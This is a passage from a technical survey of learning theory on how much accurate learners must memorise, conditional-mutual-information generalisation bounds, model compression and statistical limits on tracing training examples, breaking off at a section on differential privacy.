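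d/(α⁵n⁶)

bits about the training set, apart from logarithms. If n is of order 1/α², the optimal number for convex losses, this becomes d/n^3.5. The amount of information grows with the dimension, although the number of examples needed does not.

The hard problem, with the loss ‖θ − z‖², is essentially the strongly convex one from the tracing theorem, in which an accurate model must lie close to the mean. Livni applies a version of the fingerprinting lemma to show that each coordinate of the model must be correlated with the same coordinate of the examples. A second lemma converts this correlation into a minimum amount of information per coordinate, and summing over the coordinates gives the factor of d. The proof also divides the bound by a constant of about 3 × 10²⁸, so the bound shows how the information grows with d but can't be used to predict how much a real model holds.

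Attias and colleagues object that a single stored example can account for many bits, and this objection applies to Livni's theorem. An example in Livni's problem consists of d signs, so it can contain up to d bits, which is more than the d/n^3.5 that the theorem guarantees. The theorem is still correct, but a lower bound on the total number of bits can't rule out an accurate learner that stores only one example unless the bound exceeds what one example can contain. The tracing theorem of Attias and colleagues does rule out such a learner in high dimensions.

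Conditional mutual information avoids the problem because each example can contribute at most one bit. The objection is also weaker against Brown and colleagues, whose total is proportional to nd. In the text-prediction example, the copying errors in even the longest string amount to about 2,900 bits, so the 410,000 irrelevant bits must come from well over a hundred of the 1,000 examples.

### How more data reduces the need

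Brown and colleagues' argument depends on some subpopulations appearing only once in the training set. If there are N equally common subpopulations and the training set grows to order N log N examples, probably none appears exactly once, and the argument no longer applies. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied how the required memorisation decreases as the training set grows between these extremes. They call the same measure, I(θ̂; S | D), excess memorisation.

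Their basic problem is to recognise members of one cluster among background examples. The learner receives n examples from the cluster. A model can have information about a fresh member Z only through the training set, so it can't reveal more about Z than about S. This is the ordinary data processing inequality. A strong data processing inequality gives a better limit:

I(θ̂; Z) ≤ ρ · I(θ̂; S), with ρ below 1.

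The constant ρ depends on how closely a fresh member resembles the training set. Recognising members with an error of at most 1/3 requires I(θ̂; Z) to be at least 1/3 of a bit. The model must therefore contain at least 1/(3ρ) bits of information about the training set, which is a lot if ρ is small. A second inequality of the same kind limits how many of these bits can be about the cluster, and the rest are excess memorisation.

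In the main example, background examples are lists of d independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. In members of the cluster, each entry has a small correlation λ with the corresponding entry of a hidden centre, so the corresponding entries of two members have correlation λ². Feldman and colleagues choose λ of order d^(−1/4), which is just large enough for a learner to succeed with a single example.

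For bell-curve variables, ρ is the square of the correlation. With one training example it is λ⁴, which is of order 1/d. A bit stored about the training example therefore provides at most about 1/d of a bit about a fresh member, and the model has to store of order d bits. With n examples, averaging reduces the noise and increases ρ. The excess memorisation of any learner with a fixed error below 1/2 must be at least a constant times

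(1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n),

which is of order d/n.

A simple method comes close to this limit when n is at most of order √d. It averages the examples, keeps only about d/n coordinates of the average and compares new examples with those. With more data, each coordinate of the average is more reliable, so the classifier needs fewer of them. If d = 1,000,000, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the model must hold a million bits about a single example, 10,000 bits about a set of 100, and 1,000 bits about a set of 1,000, which is one bit per example.

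In a version with binary entries, the need to memorise almost disappears once n is large enough. The required memorisation is again about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, until n reaches order √d. Once n is a sufficiently large multiple of √d · log d, a majority vote in each coordinate almost always recovers the centre exactly. The model is then nearly the same whichever examples the learner received, so an observer who knows the distribution can learn almost nothing about those examples from it.

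The requirement falls much faster in Brown and colleagues' cluster task, where it is of order d/4ⁿ, ignoring logarithmic factors, for n up to order log d. Each additional example halves the number of irrelevant coordinates that agree across the whole sample by chance. This roughly doubles the proportion of useful coordinates among those that agree, and the number of coordinates a classifier needs varies inversely with the square of that proportion.

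Livni's bound also falls as n grows, but Feldman and colleagues think this is mostly an artefact of the proof. They note that natural algorithms with nearly optimal accuracy on that problem hold on the order of d bits however many examples they are given. So more data does not always reduce memorisation, even when the lower bound falls.

In the cluster problems, n is the number of examples from one cluster, which may be a small fraction of the dataset. Feldman and colleagues extend their bounds to mixtures of clusters and find that clusters with fewer examples contribute more to the total. Collecting more data from a long-tailed population therefore reduces the need to memorise examples from clusters the learner has already seen several times, but it also adds new clusters with only one example each.

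### Learners that memorise in only one sense

A learner can memorise heavily by one of these measures and hardly at all by another. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, keeps the whole training set and gives a new example the label of the closest stored one. If the data form two classes that lie far apart, removing any single example changes none of the classifier's predictions on the training set, so it memorises no labels in Feldman's sense. But the model contains every bit of the training data, and a tracer can identify every example.

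Conversely, when examples recur, a learner can memorise labels even though sound tracing is impossible. Suppose there are n equally common subpopulations, each consisting of a single point with an unpredictable binary label. The best learner records the labels it has seen and guesses the rest at random. The label of a singleton has a memorisation value of 1/2, because without that example the learner would guess correctly half the time. But about 63% of fresh examples are exact copies of training examples, which rules out sound tracing. The best tracer that accuses at most 5% of fresh examples accuses only about 6% of the training examples.

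Two artificial learners show that the number of bits a model memorises does not determine how many training examples can be traced. Each predicts the same label for every input, so it memorises no labels, but it attaches extra data to the model. The first attaches a single training example of d random bits. The second attaches a 40-bit hash (a short code computed from an example's contents) of every training example. A tracer can check whether an example was in the second learner's training set by computing its hash and looking for it in the list, because a fresh example will almost never match by accident.

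| Learner | Memorised labels | Bits held about the training set | Examples that a tracer identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, classes far apart | None | All | All n |
| Table of labels for recurring points | Singletons, with value 1/2 | At most one per point | Barely more than by chance |
| One attached example | None | d | 1 |
| Attached 40-bit hashes | None | At most 40n | All n |

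If the examples were medical records of a million bits each, the hashes would let anyone who already had the records identify who was in the training set, but would reveal almost nothing about what the records contain. The single attached example would expose one patient's entire record and nothing about the other patients. A lower bound on bits therefore can't replace a lower bound on traceable examples, or the other way round, unless there are too many bits to come from a few examples.

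## Whether leaked information can explain generalisation

A model that reveals little about which examples it trained on must have a small generalisation gap. This suggests that good learners might generalise because they pick up the general pattern and retain little about individual examples. Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how many bits the model reveals about which candidate in each of n pairs it trained on. For the explanation to be right, the CMI of learners that generalise well would have to become a small fraction of n as the training set grows. This happens in some classification problems. In stochastic convex optimisation (SCO), every learner that reaches its accuracy with as few examples as possible has some distribution on which it does not happen.

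### Classifiers whose error equals their leak

Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, found a case in which leak and error match exactly. They consider classifiers that fit every training label, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An observer sees only the difference between the model's losses on the two candidates of a pair. If the model gets the fresh candidate wrong, the difference reveals which candidate was in the training set, because the model never errs on training examples. If the model gets both right, the difference is zero and reveals nothing. The average number of bits per pair is therefore the probability of an error on a fresh example:

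population risk = average bits revealed per pair.

A classifier with 10,000 training images and an error of 5% reveals 500 bits in this way, adding up the pairs.

It is debatable whether this explains the error, since the observer gains a bit exactly when the model makes a mistake, so the information is nearly a count of mistakes. But bounds that use the whole model have also done well in classification. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) cite earlier work that used CMI to derive optimal worst-case rates for problems in which some allowed classifier makes no errors. They also cite useful numerical guarantees for neural networks trained with noise added at every step. They find that this success mostly does not extend to convex losses.

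### Gradient descent leaks everything and still generalises

Haghifam and colleagues derived the CMI bound for convex losses on the unit ball, gap ≤ √(8 · CMI/n). They also found a learner whose true gap is within a constant factor of the bound, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor for all learners at once. They applied the bound to gradient descent, which reaches the optimal excess risk of order 1/√n if it takes on the order of n² sufficiently small steps.

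Their simplest counterexample has d = 2n² dimensions. Each example has a 1 in one random coordinate and 0 in all the others, and the loss is −⟨θ, z⟩. Gradient descent starts at zero and moves in the direction of the average of the training examples, so the final model has positive entries at the coordinates that occur in the training set and zeros elsewhere. An observer can tell which candidate of a pair the learner used by picking the one whose coordinate has a positive entry in the model. This fails only if the unused candidate shares its coordinate with a training example, which has probability at most 1/(2n). The model therefore reveals all but about half a bit of the n hidden bits.

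With n = 100, the CMI is at least 99.5 bits (69 nats), which gives a bound of 2.35 on the gap. The loss lies between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2 and the bound is uninformative. The positive entries are about 0.1 each, so the training loss is about −0.1, the population risk is almost zero and the true gap is about 0.1.

CMI can include information that has no effect on the model's predictions, as when a learner writes its training set into the last decimal places of its parameters. Steinke and Zakynthinou had proposed a version of CMI that excludes such information by measuring only what the model's losses on the candidates reveal. In this example the losses reveal just as much as the full model, because they are about −0.1 on training examples and almost always 0 on fresh ones.

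Another common remedy is to add random noise to the finished model. Less can be learned about the training set from the noisy model, so the bound on its gap is smaller, but the amount by which the noise changed the losses must be added to that bound. Haghifam and colleagues constructed a second problem in which no noise level makes this total small. Each example is a list of random 0s and 1s, long enough that about 1.5n² coordinates are 0 in every training example. Gradient descent moves the parameters at those coordinates away from zero and leaves the rest very close to zero, so the coordinates can be identified from the model. A new example almost certainly has a 1 at one of them, which proves that it was not in the training set.

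Hiding the pattern would take noise about as large as the displaced parameters, which are of order 1/n^1.5. Noise of that size in every coordinate would change the model's losses by a constant amount. The construction needs 1.5n² · 2ⁿ dimensions, which is over 600 million for just 20 training examples. The construction rules out a general proof by this method, but it is weak evidence against adding noise in more ordinary problems. Haghifam and colleagues left open how many dimensions such a failure requires.

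### No accurate learner can avoid the problem

On some problems, every accurate learner must reveal a lot about its training set, whether or not it uses gradient descent. Livni proved this for the total number of bits a learner holds about its training set, but left the question open for CMI. Attias and colleagues then proved that, in a high-dimensional convex problem, every α-learner has a CMI of at least order 1/α² on some distribution. With a strongly convex loss, the lower bound is of order 1/α.

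The proof uses the same fingerprinting argument as Attias and colleagues' tracing theorem. They score both candidates in each pair and count the pairs in which only the training candidate passes the threshold. The expected number of such pairs is a lower bound on the CMI. The result also covers improper learners, whose models can lie outside the unit ball. For these, they change the loss so that projecting a model onto the ball never reduces its accuracy. Projection can't add information, so the original model must leak at least as much as the projected one.

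CMI and the optimal number of training examples, n, are both of order 1/α², so CMI/n and the bound that depends on it stay above a constant however accurate the learner becomes. The same is true in the strongly convex case, where CMI and n are both of order 1/α.

In the averaging example from the recall game, with n = 100 and d = 10,000, the tracer identifies essentially all the training examples without false accusations, so the CMI is close to 100 bits. That is the maximum, as *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) also notes. The bound is again about 2.35, while the true gap is 0.01. If d grows in proportion to n, the bound stays at 2.35 while the gap shrinks towards zero.

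Having more data than the learner needs tightens the bound. Training on a random subset of order 1/α² examples keeps the CMI at that order however large n is, so the bound on the generalisation gap is of order 1/(α√n) and falls to α once n reaches order 1/α⁴. For α = 0.1, that is 10,000 examples, although about 100 are enough to learn. Leaked information can therefore explain why a learner that leaves most of its data unused generalises, but not why good learners need so few examples.

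These are worst-case results, so the bound can still be useful for a particular learner on a particular distribution. But they rule out low leakage as the general reason why learning works in SCO. The reason there is often stability, meaning that changing one training example has little effect on the model's losses, even when a tracer can detect that effect.

### Showing the observer one pair at a time

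CMI assumes an observer who has all 2n candidates, and this can exaggerate the leak. Suppose a learner returns the exact average of 100 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. In principle, an observer with all 200 candidates could compute the average of every possible training set and find the only one that matches, so the CMI is 100 bits. An observer who has only one pair can tell almost nothing about which of the two was used, because a single number typically shifts the average by about 0.01, while chance variation in the other 99 shifts it by about 0.1. Added up over all 100 pairs, the information such observers would gain is only about 0.4 bits.

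The individual-sample version of CMI, which uses this sum, is never larger than ordinary CMI and also bounds the generalisation gap. But Attias and colleagues proved that it has the same lower bounds as ordinary CMI in high dimensions, of order 1/α² for proper learners with a convex loss and 1/α with a strongly convex one. Their tracer already examines one example at a time, so removing the other candidates does not weaken the tracer.

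The lower bounds also have implications for how learners can use their data. Some learners build the model from only a few of their training examples. A support vector machine, for instance, separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the examples closest to it. A sample compression scheme of size k is a learner that selects k training examples, computes the model from those alone and still fits the whole training set nearly as well as possible.

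Such a model can reveal at most which k of the 2n candidates it came from. With n = 100 and k = 5, there are about 2.5 billion choices, or 31 bits. A learner that reveals close to 100 bits must therefore use more than five examples. In general, if the CMI is a constant fraction of n, k must be as well. Attias and colleagues conclude that, in their high-dimensional problems, any compression scheme that learns from the optimal number of examples has to keep a constant fraction of them.

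In binary classification, by contrast, a class of models simple enough to learn has a compression scheme whose size does not depend on n. Compression is a standard way to prove that a classifier generalises, but in SCO it fails for essentially the same reason as CMI.

### Showing the observer only the losses

The generalisation gap is the average, over pairs, of the loss on the fresh candidate minus the loss on the training candidate. A bound on the gap therefore only needs the information in these differences. Wang and Mao proved that, for losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the average over pairs of √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that a pair's loss difference provides about its hidden bit.

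The loss difference is a single number computed from the model, so it can't reveal more than the model does and may reveal much less. The lower bounds of Attias and colleagues therefore don't apply to it. To be accurate, a learner might have to store membership information in its parameters without that information having to appear in the losses.

Yueksel proved in 2026 that accuracy forces it into the losses too, for a fairly broad class of convex problems. The main conditions are these:

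- The model is a linear predictor in the unit ball. Its loss is a smooth convex function of ⟨θ, z⟩ with a non-zero slope at zero, such as the logistic loss, and may include a penalty on large θ.
- The penalty, if there is one, must curve and grow at the same rate, as ½‖θ‖² does.
- The examples have independent entries of ±1/√d, and d is at least a constant times n. The constant is 32 for the usual losses.
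- The learner is proper and has an expected excess risk of at most α on every distribution of this kind, and it uses the optimal number of examples. This is of order 1/α with the penalty ½‖θ‖² and 1/α² with no penalty.

Every such learner has some distribution on which the loss differences reveal order n bits. The slope must be non-zero because otherwise θ = 0 would be the best model for every distribution, and a learner could return it without looking at the data. The dimension condition is also necessary, up to a logarithm. With few dimensions, a learner can round its parameters to a coarse grid without losing much accuracy, and the number of grid points then limits how much the model can reveal.

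Yueksel also worked out how much noise it takes to hide the information. If an observer sees each loss difference with added bell-curve noise of standard deviation τ, the total information in the worst case is of order

n/(1 + (τ/α)²).

Noise as large as the excess risk therefore still leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair, while noise ten times as large reduces the information roughly a hundredfold. In the averaging example, the loss differences are about 0.01 in size and α is 0.005. Noise with τ = 0.05 would reduce the leaked information from nearly 100 bits to about 3.

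The lower bound in this formula follows from the inequality I ≥ gap²/(2 ln 2 · r²) bits, where r is the root-mean-square loss difference. Yueksel shows that, averaged over a suitable range of distributions, an accurate learner has a gap of at least order α and an r of at most order α, so the information per pair is at least a constant. Noise leaves the average difference unchanged but adds τ² to r², so the lower bound becomes α²/(α² + τ²), or 1/(1 + (τ/α)²), up to a constant. For the upper bound, an accurate model's loss differences are typically within order α of those of the best possible model. The best model's differences do not depend on the training set, so noise much larger than α hides nearly all the information that the accurate model's differences carry about it.

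The theorem's constants are loose. For the loss of the averaging example with the penalty ½‖θ‖², the theorem guarantees a leak of only about 0.0004 bits per pair, whereas the loss differences in Yueksel's nine runs with averages and logistic regressions revealed an estimated 0.888 to 0.915 bits per pair. For the averages, Wang and Mao's bound never fell below about 2.09. It was 128 times the true gap with 50 examples and 6,290 times with 3,000. The logistic regressions all had small parameters, at which the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, so they are not a very independent test.

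### Why the bounds fail

The problem is how the bounds convert bits into loss. Wang and Mao's bound assumes a loss between 0 and 1. For any other loss, one multiplies the bound by the loss's range, which is its highest possible value minus its lowest. In the averaging example the range is 2, so the bound allows for a loss difference of 2 with every revealed bit, although the actual differences are about 0.01.

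In the classification example, by contrast, every bit the observer gains comes with a loss difference of 1, the full range, so information can equal the error. With a smooth loss in high dimensions, an observer can identify the training example from a difference too small to matter for the model's performance.

Yueksel gives an example of two learners that leak the same number of bits but have very different generalisation gaps. One returns the average of its training examples, which is the best fit for the loss −⟨θ, z⟩ + ½‖θ‖². The other returns the best fit for −⟨θ, z⟩ + ¼‖θ‖⁴, which points in the same direction but is longer. Anyone who has one of the models can calculate the other, so the two have the same CMI and are equally easy to trace. But with a million training examples and a distribution whose mean is zero, the longer model's loss differences are about 100 times as large, and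 so is its generalisation gap. No bound that uses only the CMI and n can account for this difference. Noise of 0.0001 on the loss differences would leave at most 300 bits visible for the shorter model and at least 125,000 for the longer one.

The obvious repair is to replace the range with the typical size of a loss difference, r. Rearranging the inequality used above gives

gap ≤ r · √(2 ln 2 · I),

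with I in bits per pair. For the averaging example, r is about 0.0101 and I is nearly 1, so the bound is 0.012. That is very close to the true gap of 0.01, and Yueksel shows that this bound has the right order for every accurate learner in the class, averaged over the same range of distributions.

The information contributes almost nothing to this success. The average of a set of numbers can't exceed their root mean square, so the gap is at most r however much information leaks. In the averaging example this gives a bound of 0.0101, slightly better than the one that uses information. Information improves on r only if the leak is below about 0.72 bits per pair. Even then, the improvement is at most a constant factor for these learners, because accuracy keeps the average leak above a constant. In Yueksel's measurements for averages, r alone was only 12–13% above the gap.

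Adding noise as large as the range has a similar result, because it leaves so little information that multiplying by the range no longer makes the bound large. With τ = 2 in the averaging example, the bound is about 0.014. But Yueksel points out that a direct argument that doesn't use information gives a bound smaller by a factor of √2, and in this example that smaller bound is almost exactly the true gap.

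So for these learners, the size of the loss differences, not the information in them, explains the small gap. This result does not cover bounds that measure the information in something other than the loss differences. Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that the failures are not inherent in CMI, because applying it to a compressed copy of the model gives a bound that shrinks as 1/√n on the problems of Attias and colleagues. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) cautions on this basis against interpreting the necessity of memorisation too broadly.

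## The view that good generalisation does not need memorisation

Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that "memorization is not necessary for good generalization". They convert any learner, however much it leaks, into another with almost the same generalisation gap. No tracer can soundly identify a constant fraction of the new learner's training set. Both this result and the tracing theorem are correct, despite the apparent contradiction, because Sefidgaran and colleagues measure generalisation by the gap, while Attias and colleagues require a low excess risk. The new learner can lose the original's accuracy even though its gap is almost the same.

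### Compressing a trained model

The construction starts from a finished model θ̂ in the unit ball, a list of d numbers, and has four steps:

1. Choose a small number k and fill a table G, with d rows and k columns, with independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The table has nothing to do with the data.
2. Project the model to k dimensions by taking its inner product with each column of G. If the resulting list of k numbers has a length above a cut-off of about 1, replace it with zeros.
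3. Add noise drawn uniformly from the k-dimensional ball of radius ν. This blurs the k numbers, much as rounding would.
4. Project back to d dimensions by multiplying each column of G by its blurred number and adding up the columns. The result is the compressed model θ̃.

Projecting down and back up returns the original model on average. For any fixed example z, the average of ⟨θ̃, z⟩ over the random choices is ⟨θ̂, z⟩, apart from a small error due to the cut-off. For a single choice of G, the two inner products can differ by order 1/√k.

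The blur limits what the compressed model can reveal. If the cut-off is c, the blurred point always lies in a ball of radius c + ν. For any one trained model, it is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius ν. The larger ball has ((c + ν)/ν)^k times the volume of the smaller one, and this ratio limits how well the point can distinguish between models. The conditional mutual information (CMI) of the compressed model is therefore at most

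k · ln((c + ν)/ν) nats,

for every learner, every distribution and every n and d, even if the observer knows G. With k = 1, c = 1 and ν = 0.4, this is about 1.8 bits for the whole training set.

We can apply these settings to the averaging example from the recall game, with n = 100, d = 10,000 and a mean-zero distribution. The average of the examples has length about 0.1 and reveals nearly 100 bits. Its projection is a single number of typical size 0.1, and the blur shifts it by up to 0.4 in either direction. For the loss −⟨θ, z⟩, the expected gap of the compressed model is still 0.01. The tracer's score still averages 0.01 on training examples and 0 on fresh ones. But its standard deviation rises from 0.001 to about 0.25, so the tracer can no longer distinguish training examples from fresh ones.

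But the gap is the same only on average. In a single run, the compressed model's gap is typically about 0.03 above or below 0.01.

### A bound that shrinks with more data

Sefidgaran and colleagues first use compression to repair the CMI bound, which stays above a constant for accurate learners on the hard problems of Attias and colleagues. Their idea is to bound the gap of the compressed model and then add whatever the compression changed:

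gap ≤ E[√(2 · Δ · CMI(θ̃)/n)] + e.

Here CMI(θ̃) is the information that the compressed model reveals for a given table G and given candidates. Δ is the mean squared difference between the compressed model's losses on the two candidates of a pair. The last term, e, limits how far the original model's expected gap can exceed that of the compressed model. The bound applies to the original model, and the compressed model is used only in the proof.

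The convex problem of Attias and colleagues has the loss −L⟨θ, z⟩, where L is the maximum slope of the loss, the examples have length at most 1, and the models lie in a ball of radius R. Projecting to a single dimension is enough here. With L = R = 1, the information term is at most 4.43/√n and the compression term at most 2.63/√n. Sefidgaran and colleagues round the total up, which for general L and R gives

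gap ≤ 8LR/√n.

This holds for every learner that stays in the ball, every distribution and any number of dimensions. In the averaging example, the bound is 0.8, compared with 2.35 for the ordinary CMI bound and a true gap of 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls to 0.08.

The same bound applies when the loss includes the penalty ½‖θ‖². The penalty depends only on the model, so it adds the same amount to the population risk and the training loss and cancels out of the gap between them. But with this penalty, learning takes only order 1/α examples, so the bound is of order √α, which is much larger than α. The bound also applies to the problem Livni used to show that accurate models hold many bits of information about their training data, because the squared distance between θ and z differs from a multiple of their inner product only by terms that also cancel out of the gap.

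On these problems, however, a bound of this kind can be proved without information theory. The gap is L times the inner product of the model with the difference between the average of the training examples and the true mean. The proof by Sefidgaran and colleagues already shows that this difference typically has length at most 2/√n. A model in the ball has length at most R, so the gap is at most 2LR/√n, a quarter of the information bound. The longer, information-theoretic proof shows that a bound based on CMI can have the right dependence on n, which the results of Attias and colleagues had put in doubt.

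The method also works even if the loss is not convex, as long as the loss has limited slope and depends on the example through an inner product with θ. For such losses, Sefidgaran and colleagues project to about √n dimensions and get a bound of order 1/n^(1/4). They think a standard argument without information theory would give 1/√n here too, and that a finer version of their own proof might match it. They also report that earlier work used compression to get a bound of order 1/n on a counterexample by Haghifam and colleagues.

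### Low information rules out large-scale tracing

Sefidgaran and colleagues connect CMI to tracing with a theorem that applies to any learning problem, convex or not. Suppose a learner's CMI grows more slowly than n, so that the number of bits per training example tends to zero. If an adversary is ξ-sound over the whole run and recalls at least m training examples with probability q, then either m is a vanishing fraction of n, or ξ is at least q. In the second case, the adversary does no better than a dummy whose output doesn't depend on the example.

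The proof turns a successful tracer into an algorithm that guesses the hidden bits. For each pair of candidates, the algorithm runs the tracer on both. If the tracer flags exactly one as a training example, the algorithm picks that one. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and the tracer recalls half of the training examples with probability q, where q exceeds ξ by 0.3. Then in at least 30% of runs, the tracer accuses at least 5,000 training examples and no fresh ones. In those runs the guesser gets at least 5,000 pairs right for certain and about half of the rest by guessing, for a total of about 7,500 or more. Blind guessing would get 5,000 right on average, with a chance below 1 in 2^1187 of getting 7,000 or more.

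By a version of Fano's inequality for approximate recovery, a guesser with this advantage must receive at least p log₂(1/q) − 1 bits of information, where p is its probability of success and q is the blind guesser's. Here that is about 0.3 × 1,187 − 1, or 355 bits. This bound grows in proportion to n, so a model whose CMI grows more slowly than n cannot provide enough information once n is large.

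A tracer that wrongly flags just one fresh example as a training example in every run fails soundness over the whole run. Few people would find that failure reassuring if the tracer also identified half the training set. The theorem also addresses this case. A tracer that identifies a constant fraction of the training set with a constant probability must also flag a constant fraction of the fresh examples with some constant probability.

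*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* makes that part much sharper. Its main tool limits how much more likely an event can be under one probability distribution than under another, given a measure of the distance between them. The result is that if a tracer recalls at least a fraction a of the training set with probability q, then for every β below a, it accuses more than βn fresh examples with probability at least q − o(1), where o(1) vanishes as n grows.

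The guesser beats chance whenever the tracer accuses clearly more training examples than fresh ones. If the tracer accuses at least a·n training examples and at most β·n fresh ones, the guesser gets at least (1 + a − β)n/2 pairs right in expectation. If the model contains little information, such runs must be rare, so in nearly all runs with high recall the tracer must make almost as many false accusations as correct ones.

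For example, suppose a tracer correctly identifies half the training set with probability 1/3. One setting of the earlier theorem guarantees that it also wrongly flags about 9% of the fresh examples with probability at least 1/12. According to the 2026 theorem, it wrongly flags more than 49% of them with probability close to 1/3. When a tracer flags nearly equal shares of training and fresh examples, its output barely distinguishes the two.

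### A compressed counterpart for every learner

Sefidgaran and colleagues support the claim about memorisation by combining the compression with the limit on tracers, for the convex problem above with L = R = 1. For every learner that stays in the unit ball and every r > 0, they project to k = 500 · r · ln n dimensions. The expected gaps of the original and compressed models then differ by at most order n^(−r). The CMI of the compressed model is only of order log n, so no tracer can soundly recall a constant fraction of the training set. This holds even if the tracer knows G, and it holds for every distribution because the volume argument does not depend on the distribution.

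Because of its constants, the guarantee is weak unless the training set is large. With r = 1, the limit on the CMI is about 8,800 bits for 10,000 examples, which rules out very little. For a million examples it is about 13,000 bits, or 1.3% of the maximum, but even that limit is compatible with a tracer that identifies thousands of people.

### How the compressed model escapes the tracing theorem

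If the original learner is accurate, the tracing theorem applies to it, so for some data distribution many of its training examples can be identified from the trained model. The compressed learner has nearly the same generalisation gap, but its models don't reveal those examples. Sefidgaran and colleagues explain that the tracing theorem doesn't apply to the compressed learner because its models lie outside the unit ball.

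The average squared length of the compressed model is roughly d/k times that of the original. The compressed model has an error of order 1/√k in each of d directions, so the squared errors add up to about d/k. With k of order log n and d of order n² log n, as in the tracing theorem, the squared length grows as n². If d is of order n⁴ log n, as in the published version of that theorem, it grows as n⁴.

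This breaks the tracing proof in two places. First, for a model of length √(d/k), a fresh example's score has a standard deviation of order 1/√k instead of 1/√d, up to the weights, so raising the dimension no longer makes false accusations rarer. Second, the upper bound on the sum of the squared scores, which forces the correlation to spread over many training examples, grows with the squared length of the model.

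The loss used so far, −⟨θ, z⟩, does not penalise the extra length. Adding ½‖θ‖² to the loss introduces a penalty that cancels out of the gap but not out of the risk. The excess risk is then half the squared distance between the model and the mean of the distribution. For the compressed model, this is about d/(2k) if the original has a length near 1.

In the averaging example, the compressed model has a typical length of about 25, compared with 0.1 for the original. Both models have a gap of 0.01, but compression raises the excess risk from 0.005 to about 317.

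The strongly convex problem also shows that boundedness is not the whole explanation. Attias and colleagues let the parameters in that problem be any list of d numbers, so models outside the ball are allowed, and their theorem still covers every accurate learner. The compressed learner is exempt from the theorem only because it is no longer accurate.

The lower bound on CMI that Attias and colleagues prove for the loss −⟨θ, z⟩ also covers models outside the ball, because they extend the loss to those models. The extended loss of a model θ outside the ball is the minimum, over all models w in the ball, of the ordinary loss of w plus the distance from θ to w.

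A compressed model does badly under the extended loss. Its loss is at least its length minus 2, which is at least 19 on average in the averaging example, while the best model has a risk of 0. Shrinking the compressed model to fit inside the ball would not restore its accuracy, because this would divide its correlation with the mean by its length. The resulting model would be hardly better than one that ignores the data.

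### What the compression result proves about accuracy

In an appendix, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove a version for population risk instead of the gap. It covers only the loss −⟨θ, z⟩ and allows any r below 1/2. For each distribution and each learner, some projection to about n^(2r) dimensions gives a compressed model whose expected risk differs from the original's by at most order n^(−r). Again, no tracer can soundly recall a constant fraction of the examples.

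The restriction to r below 1/2 matters because the best possible excess risk is of order n^(−1/2). With a million examples and r = 0.4, ignoring constants, compression can add 0.004 to an excess risk of 0.001. Setting r to 1/2 would require about n dimensions, and the limit on the CMI would be of order n, which gives no protection. The appendix also mentions faster rates with only order log n dimensions, but the method it cites limits only how much lower the compressed model's risk can be, so the risk could still be much higher.

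The projection may also depend on the distribution. The limit on the CMI holds for any projection, but the theorem guarantees similar risks only on the distribution it was chosen for. If we may tailor the output to a known distribution, we could also use a fixed model, such as the learner's average output over all possible training sets. For this loss, that average has exactly the same expected risk as the learner and reveals nothing about the actual training set.

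A learner that trains on a random subset of n^(2r) examples does at least as well as compression in most respects. Its excess risk is also of order n^(−r), up to a logarithmic factor, and it exposes at most n^(2r) examples. Its output stays inside the ball, and it works for every convex loss with bounded slope without knowledge of the distribution. Compression has the advantage of working from a finished model, without access to the training data.

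More fundamentally, accuracy means little for this loss once models may leave the ball. Suppose a learner multiplies its first training example by 1/(4α) and ignores the rest. If μ is the mean of the distribution, the learner's expected risk is −‖μ‖²/(4α), while the best model in the ball has risk −‖μ‖. The learner's expected risk therefore exceeds the best model's by at most α, whatever the distribution. With α = 0.01, it reaches the target accuracy on average with one example, whereas learning inside the ball takes on the order of 10,000. This learner exposes only one person's data, but that is not evidence that accurate learning is possible without memorisation.

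### A small gap without tracing

Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore show that a learner for these convex problems can have a small generalisation gap without being traceable. They do not show that such a learner can reach the best possible accuracy, and the theorems of Attias and colleagues rule this out in high dimensions.

Even a learner that always returns θ = 0 has a small generalisation gap and does not allow tracing. The table compares it with learners that return the average of the examples or a compressed copy of that average, for n = 100 and d = 10,000. The first three rows are for a distribution with mean zero. The last row includes ½‖θ‖² in the loss and gives the highest excess risk over all distributions on the same examples.

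| | Average of the examples | Compressed copy, k = 1 | Always θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bits revealed about the training set | Nearly 100 | At most 1.8 | 0 |
| Typical length of the model | 0.1 | 25 | 0 |
| Highest excess risk | 0.005 | At least 317 | 0.5 |

The constant learner has a smaller gap than the compressed copy, reveals less and is far more accurate in the worst case. The theorem adds that compression can closely reproduce the gap of any chosen learner, even one that leaks almost everything, not just achieve some small gap.

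For the loss −⟨θ, z⟩, a simpler way to do this is also available, which is to add an independent random number from a standard normal distribution to each parameter of any model in the unit ball. The noise averages to zero, so the expected gap and the expected risk stay the same on every distribution. The noisy model contains less than one bit of information about the training set because the noise is much larger than the original model. The noisy model's length is about √d, so it has the same weakness as the compressed copy.

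The limit on tracers is more widely useful because it does not depend on compression or on this loss. If a problem has an accurate learner with low CMI, using that learner prevents large-scale tracing without reducing accuracy. For example, Steinke and Zakynthinou's learner for an unknown cut-off has a CMI of less than two bits. It predicts accurately when the labels follow a cut-off, yet no sound tracer can identify a constant fraction of its training examples.

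## Where differential privacy ends and tracing begins

A learner that reveals only a few bits about its training set prevents large-scale tracing, but it may still expose one or two people completely. Differential privacy protects every example but reduces accuracy. In stochastic convex optimisation (SCO), private learners expose almost nobody, but on some problems every learner that is more accurate than the private ones exposes many training examples.

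### How privacy limits a tracer

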